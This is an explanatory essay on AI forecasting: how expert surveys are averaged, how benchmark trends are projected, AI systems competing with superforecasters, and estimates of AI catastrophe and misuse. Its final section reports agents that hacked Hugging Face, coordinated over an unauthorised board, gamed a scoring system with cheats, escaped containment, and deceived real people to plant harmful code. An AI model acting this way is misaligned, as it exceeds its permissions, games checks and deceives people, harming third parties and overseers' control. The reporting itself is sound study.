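The method of averaging matters when people disagree. Suppose three researchers give AGI a 1%, a 5% and a 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. The 90% answer raises the mean a lot, but the median would still be 5% if that researcher had said 6%. Real answers were often this far apart. For the years 2080 and 2100, many respondents put the chance of automating every occupation near zero and many others near 100%, so an average between the two describes few of them.

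Adamczewski recalculated the results, combining the two questions and using medians:

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. He also considered averaging the odds geometrically, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, this method gives 3.2%, and if the second person says 0.1% instead, it gives 1.0%. The ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. But the geometric method doesn't work for the survey, because a single answer of 0% would make the group's estimate 0%.

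Adamczewski is much more confident that reports should show how much respondents disagreed. For 2048, the middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60%. He also found that people quote the task date, the familiar 2047, far more often than the later occupation date, although the two questions are nearly the same.

Organisers can also misdescribe answers they collected carefully. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute showed its panel three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's figure for rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't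 mean they have a 55% chance of winning. The Institute corrected its report.

The average share a forecaster expects can be far from the share they think most likely. Someone might think there is a 51% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel would agree on it, and a 49% chance of hardly any progress. On average, they expect 51% of the panel to say progress was rapid, but the single most likely share is 100%, and either would be a reasonable answer. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI completing about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The Institute replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, so someone who expected less could still choose "slow".

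None of this is a reason to move the forecast dates earlier or later. Alexander warns that people who hear that forecasts are unreliable often conclude that AGI must be further off or closer than predicted, depending on what they already believed.

### Projecting a test score

Another mistake is to extend a benchmark score in a straight line. Scores tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top, so it is better to project the odds, meaning the ratio of problems solved to problems failed. Suppose the best score rises from 10% to 25% in a year. The odds have tripled, from 1:9 to 1:3. If they triple in each of the next two years, they reach 1:1 and then 3:1, which are scores of 50% and 75%. A straight line would add 15 points a year, giving 40% and then 55%.

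| Years after the first score | Straight line | Odds tripling each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 55% | 75% |
| 4 | 70% | 90% |

METR's formula for time horizons shows why the odds might grow like this. If an agent has a horizon of h, its odds of success on a task that takes a person time t are

odds = (h/t)ᵇ

Each time the horizon doubles, the odds of success on a given task grow by a factor of 2ᵇ, whatever they were before. Steady progress in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor each year. On a benchmark that mixes easy and very hard tasks, the overall score rises more gradually, because success rates on different tasks rise fastest at different times.

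The method would have worked well on FrontierMath from the right starting point. The best score was 2% late in 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Repeating that growth in the odds gives 96% for the end of 2026, while a straight line gives 79%. Models had reached 94% by September. But starting from the score of about 25% that OpenAI announced in December 2024 would have given only about 58%, hardly better than the straight line's 56%.

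Projecting the odds would have greatly overestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. The best score rose from 6.9% in 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022. If the odds had kept growing at the same rate, the score would have reached about 93% a year later, but it was 69.6%. Part of the first jump came from researchers starting to try hard on MATH, which can happen only once. Odds are also unreliable when scores are very low. On a test with 300 problems, a model that solves two instead of one roughly doubles its odds, and the difference may be luck.

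The calculation also assumes that the score can reach 100%. If faulty questions limit it to 60%, calculating the odds against that ceiling projects the rise from 10% to 25% to about 43% and then 54%, close to the straight line. Forecasters can't tell from two early scores which ceiling is right.

That problem is worse for trends other than benchmark scores, because nobody knows their ceiling. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. Modis has long argued with Ray Kurzweil over whether technology as a whole is following an exponential curve or the first half of an S-curve. The two curves look almost the same until growth begins to slow, so past data can't settle the argument.

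### Knowing AI and forecasting it

A researcher can be very good at building AI without knowing how fast the field will improve, since most researchers work on one small part of the problem. Alexander points out that many survey respondents had written a vision program or helped robot arms assemble cars, and may never have thought about the date of AGI until they took the survey.

Policymakers often defer to such people anyway. In May 2023 many prominent researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the warnings of "scientists and experts" when he proposed steps towards governing AI globally. Fisher and Severini object that he presented one side of a deep disagreement as the view of experts in general.

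Fisher and Severini argue that the disagreement is mostly about non-technical questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological progress will speed up or stall. No experiment on current models settles these questions, so they want governments to consult historians, philosophers and political theorists as well.

Fisher and Severini's criticism of deference is fair, but they ask too much of people who expect AGI soon. They say such people must argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially, but someone who expects AGI within ten years needs only a few measured trends to last several more years. Technical knowledge also seems to help over short periods, since domain experts did better than superforecasters on the main AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Fisher and Severini offer no comparable record for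 historians or philosophers. Asking historians and philosophers questions that resolve within a year or two would test whether they forecast AI better.

Poll results can also depend on who counts as an expert. Nick Bostrom relied on polls from the early 2010s for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and people who attend a conference on AGI are more likely than other researchers to think AGI is coming.

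Experts may also have reasons to misstate what they believe. Company leaders need investors and staff, and a promise of AGI soon attracts both. Marc Andreessen has accused executives who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would keep out competitors, but he invests in AI and could lose money if governments restrict it. A critic known for calling AI overrated has a reputation to protect. Geoffrey Hinton more charitably attributes experts' disagreement about the dangers to temperament, and describes himself as "mildly depressed".

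A forecaster's motive to predict a particular outcome makes the forecast weaker evidence, but doesn't make it wrong. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if the company's private results support it, and a 60% chance if they don't. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise a 10% forecast to about 14%. An admission against the speaker's interest, such as a company leader conceding a delay or a sceptic conceding a bet, is stronger evidence. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

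### Simple rules and pooled forecasts

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat two rules that need no judgement, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change works well on such questions, but it would have done very badly on the tournament's AI benchmarks.

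Pooling the forecasts by taking their median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. There was weak evidence that the pooled forecasts beat a forecast of no change, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

Pooling works because some people guess too high and others too low. If each person's error has variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of

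σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging a hundred forecasts cuts the typical error to a tenth of one person's if the errors are independent, but only to about 71% if their correlation is 0.5, and adding more people then hardly helps. AI forecasters read the same news and benchmarks, so their errors are often correlated. The superforecasters' 2.3% probability of Olympiad gold was already a group forecast. A median can't correct a mistake that most respondents share, such as underestimating AI companies' 2025 revenue.

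AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, even for a skilled crowd. Asterisk reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple base rate, calculated with Laplace's rule, by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 on the AI questions. The smaller margin may simply mean that these AI questions were harder.

For a benchmark with several past scores, a sensible starting point is therefore to extend the trend in the odds. Forecasters can then each adjust it for specific reasons, such as a planned increase in computing power, and pool their adjustments. This combination hasn't been tested as a whole on AI questions, and it can't help where nobody has measured a trend, as with much ordinary work.

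### AI systems as forecasters

AI has made careful forecasts much cheaper. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), Scott Alexander asked one AI system how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Its forecast of 7% took five minutes, cost him $8 and cited 212 sources. A team of superforecasters might have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. Another company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, though they could all be wrong.

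Larger comparisons suggest that the best AI systems now forecast at close to the level of skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports results from a test with two kinds of question. Software generates the "dataset" questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and the "market" questions come from forecasting sites. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models, so it too relies on pooling.

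If Cassi's system were as accurate as superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with equal skill but doesn't prove it.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters had little chance to update and worked mostly alone, although teams do better. The AI systems answered different questions, so the Institute had to adjust for difficulty. Some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, were also much like dataset questions. A system may also score well by copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

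The last objection is serious for market questions, but the dataset questions have no market price to copy, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on them in preliminary results. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that when developers enter many systems, one may eventually pass the human score by luck.

In a contest on Metaculus, professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions each season, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score of a team of the ten best bots against a team of ten professionals, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

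| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Good Judgment had cited this contest as one professionals kept winning by a large margin. In the last two seasons, their lead has been too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the ten best, so pooling works better when it leaves out the weakest forecasters.

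Trend extrapolation predicted this progress fairly well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity in November 2026 from past scores, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In a survey published in February 2026, the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Beating the score is harder than matching it, so those forecasts are still open, but the later dates look too far off.

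Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't get meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because the events are too random. Randomness does set some limit. If the best available evidence gives an event a 30% chance, even a forecaster who says exactly 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, rather than a perfect 0. Nobody knows how close skilled people already are to that limit. If AI matched them, that would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it would also happen if AI were on its way to surpassing people. Alexander thinks the next two years should settle whether the prediction is right.

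These results are only weak evidence about how well AI systems forecast AI. Metaculus includes "AI itself" among its tournament's topics, but the scores above combine all topics, and most of the questions resolve within months. Superforecasters are also a low standard on this subject, as the 2022 tournament showed. Alexander asked two systems about a US–China treaty to slow AI down, which people in his own movement are working towards. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. He rejects these forecasts, though he admits that it looks bad to reject the first answer he disliked. He argues that such a treaty is unlike the questions on which these systems have done well, and that AI experts have often predicted AI's course better than superforecasters have.

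## What the record says about danger

Someone can correctly forecast what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about how much harm it will cause. Most checkable forecasts are about ability, such as AI's test scores and the length of the tasks it can complete. When people draw conclusions about danger from those forecasts or from the nature of computers, they often skip a step in the reasoning.

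### From ability to danger

The argument for dismissing the danger is that AI is only a computer, so it has no aims of its own and people can switch it off. That makes AI safe only if a system without its own aims won't do serious harm unless somebody tells it to, and if people will notice any harm in time and be willing to stop the machine. They may be unwilling if they depend on it. A bank can switch off its computers today, but it couldn't operate while they were off.

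People alarmed about AI argue that forecasters underestimated its progress, so they have probably underestimated its danger too. That follows only if the forecasters gave low estimates of danger because they expected AI to be less capable. They might instead have expected people to defend themselves well, or safety measures to improve along with the systems.

Participants in the 2022 tournament argued about these missing premises. Hadshar, who summarised their arguments with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that some teams expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because the risk would be obvious. Others expected people to hand over control because AI would be much more efficient. Some thought AI would have no ill intent, while others replied that a system pursuing almost any goal might have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Sceptics pointed out that killing everyone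 would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places.

In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. Hadshar compares these estimates with the same people's earlier forecasts of extinction caused by AI. The comparison shows how much of the disagreement was about AI's abilities.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
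|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

When they assumed AGI would exist, superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction this century, and experts tripled theirs. Faster progress is therefore a reason for both groups to worry more. But the experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times as high after it, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen once AGI existed. A superforecaster who was badly wrong about benchmarks could correct that mistake and still put the chance of extinction at about 1%.

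The comparison is rough, because the second question defined extinction less precisely and didn't require AI to be the cause. It also assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, with no exact date. The estimates for 2200 suggest that superforecasters thought the danger would grow over time, so they might give more than 1% if AGI came in 2030.

### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The tournament also asked everyone directly about AI catastrophe, which it defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar gives these medians:

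| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. These results don't give us a reason to side with either the worried forecasters or the calm ones.

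Skill and beliefs about danger could still be related despite a correlation near zero, because luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions and can hide a real connection. If skill explained only a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and beliefs would appear as 0.2 (0.4 × √0.25). Nobody has yet shown a connection, so neither camp can use its scores as evidence about catastrophe.

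People who are alarmed about AI can cite the domain experts, who gave higher risk figures than the superforecasters and did better on the main AI questions. But those questions were about benchmarks and a mathematics contest, and knowing how fast test scores rise doesn't tell anyone whether companies will monitor their systems or governments will act. People who are less worried can cite the superforecasters' better general record, but it comes mostly from questions that resolved within about a year, none of which was about an unprecedented danger.

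Another result seems to favour the calmer side, but the evidence is weak. No one could check forecasts for 2050 or 2100 during the tournament, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for the AI experts as a whole, but that top fifth was only five people. Predicting opinions is also a different skill from predicting events. Superforecasters beat experts at predicting opinions only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

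Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly moved either side, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues think this fits a tendency to look for confirming evidence when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. But someone who fears systems that don't exist yet has no reason to make extreme forecasts about next year, and the superforecasters who gave low estimates for 2100 face just as little risk of embarrassment.

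Waiting won't quickly settle which group to trust either. The superforecasters gave a 97.9% chance that there would be no AI catastrophe by 2100, and the experts gave 88%. If none happens, Bayes' rule implies that someone who had trusted the groups equally should then trust the superforecasters only 1.1 times as much as the experts. A catastrophe would favour the experts by a factor of 5.6, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

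Forecasters can consider a risk unlikely and still take it seriously. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI. But when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Warnings that people can check

Warnings about smaller harms are easier to compare with events. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained only to predict the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and released a much smaller version. Some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing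 AI* (2019).

OpenAI released the full model that November. Its announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though there had been some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. The company added that it couldn't know of every threat and that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable. The fear looks exaggerated for GPT-2, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Until then the public had been able to use only the smaller versions, so the lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't show whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary.

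The fears about the 2024 elections were tested more fully, because by then anyone could use far better models. That January, a World Economic Forum survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation, which AI would make easier to produce, as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. But no large wave of successful manipulation followed. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections. That count excludes fakes that nobody recognised, so it can't rule out some influence.

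People who gave these warnings were right that AI could write plausible false news and imitate a politician's voice, but wrong that this would sway voters. Propagandists had plenty of false material before AI, and adding more doesn't make voters believe it.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about biology by underestimating AI's progress. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that standard until after 2030, but when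 the researchers had the test run, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it.

This is the best case for the alarmed argument, because the experts had themselves linked ability to danger. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models secure against misuse and suppliers of genetic material had to screen customers and orders.

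But a high score on a written test doesn't show that a model can help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on tasks that together resembled making a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models with some safety filters off.

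| Novices who completed the three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, collected the forecasts from 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the result was known. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16% for the group with AI. Virologists knew the work best but did worst, with 40%. The superforecasters' caution helped them on this question, though it had hurt them on AI benchmarks.

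Only nine people finished all three tasks, too few to reveal a modest benefit from AI, so the trial doesn't show that AI was useless. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

The result may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. But the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected little change. After they learned the result, their median forecast for the group with AI was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030.

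Their estimates of an outbreak changed even less. Of the 65 who answered again, 30 kept their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The starting median was 0.3% even though AI had already passed the virology test, which experts in the earlier study had said would mean a risk of 1.5%. The two groups had different members and the second survey counted a slightly wider range of outbreaks, so the difference does not prove that anyone contradicted themselves. But it is a reason to doubt that people will judge the danger of an AI ability, once it arrives, as they said they would.

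### Programs that did what nobody asked

In July 2026 two groups of AI agents attacked real targets during tests without being asked to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents came to spend several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work separately, but Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and that agents worked together to get the test's scoring system to accept cheats.

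The other case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times, and its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived real people in the attempt. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

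These incidents count against the claim that a program only does what people tell it to do. The agents were still programs following instructions at the lowest level, but people who find the claim reassuring take it to mean that a computer won't do harm unless somebody asks it to. AISI never asked for deception. The agent deceived people because that seemed a way to finish its assigned task, and it needed no malice or further aim to do so.

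The off switch worked, but only after someone noticed a problem. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the unauthorised activity had already gone on from 25 to 28 July. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their containment, while AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. In each case, he said, nobody was monitoring the agents.

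AISI's own choices partly explain what happened. It had switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse and hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but in others the agent misbehaved even though it could have solved the task within them. When AISI published its report, it didn't yet know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, or how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

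Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the OpenAI case, calls it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The case makes some alarming possibilities more credible, especially that large numbers of agents might cooperate against their developers' wishes. But a catastrophe would require much more than that. The agents were trying to do well on tests, and AISI's agents didn't try to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

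Even fairly strong evidence of this kind would leave the two groups of forecasters far apart. If such incidents were three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe by 2100 as in one that isn't, the superforecasters' estimate would rise from 2.13% to about 6%, and the experts' from 12% to about 29%. The true ratio may be smaller, because badly supervised agents would probably break rules in both worlds. Agents that resisted shutdown in ordinary commercial use, with safeguards on and people watching, would be much stronger evidence of catastrophic danger.
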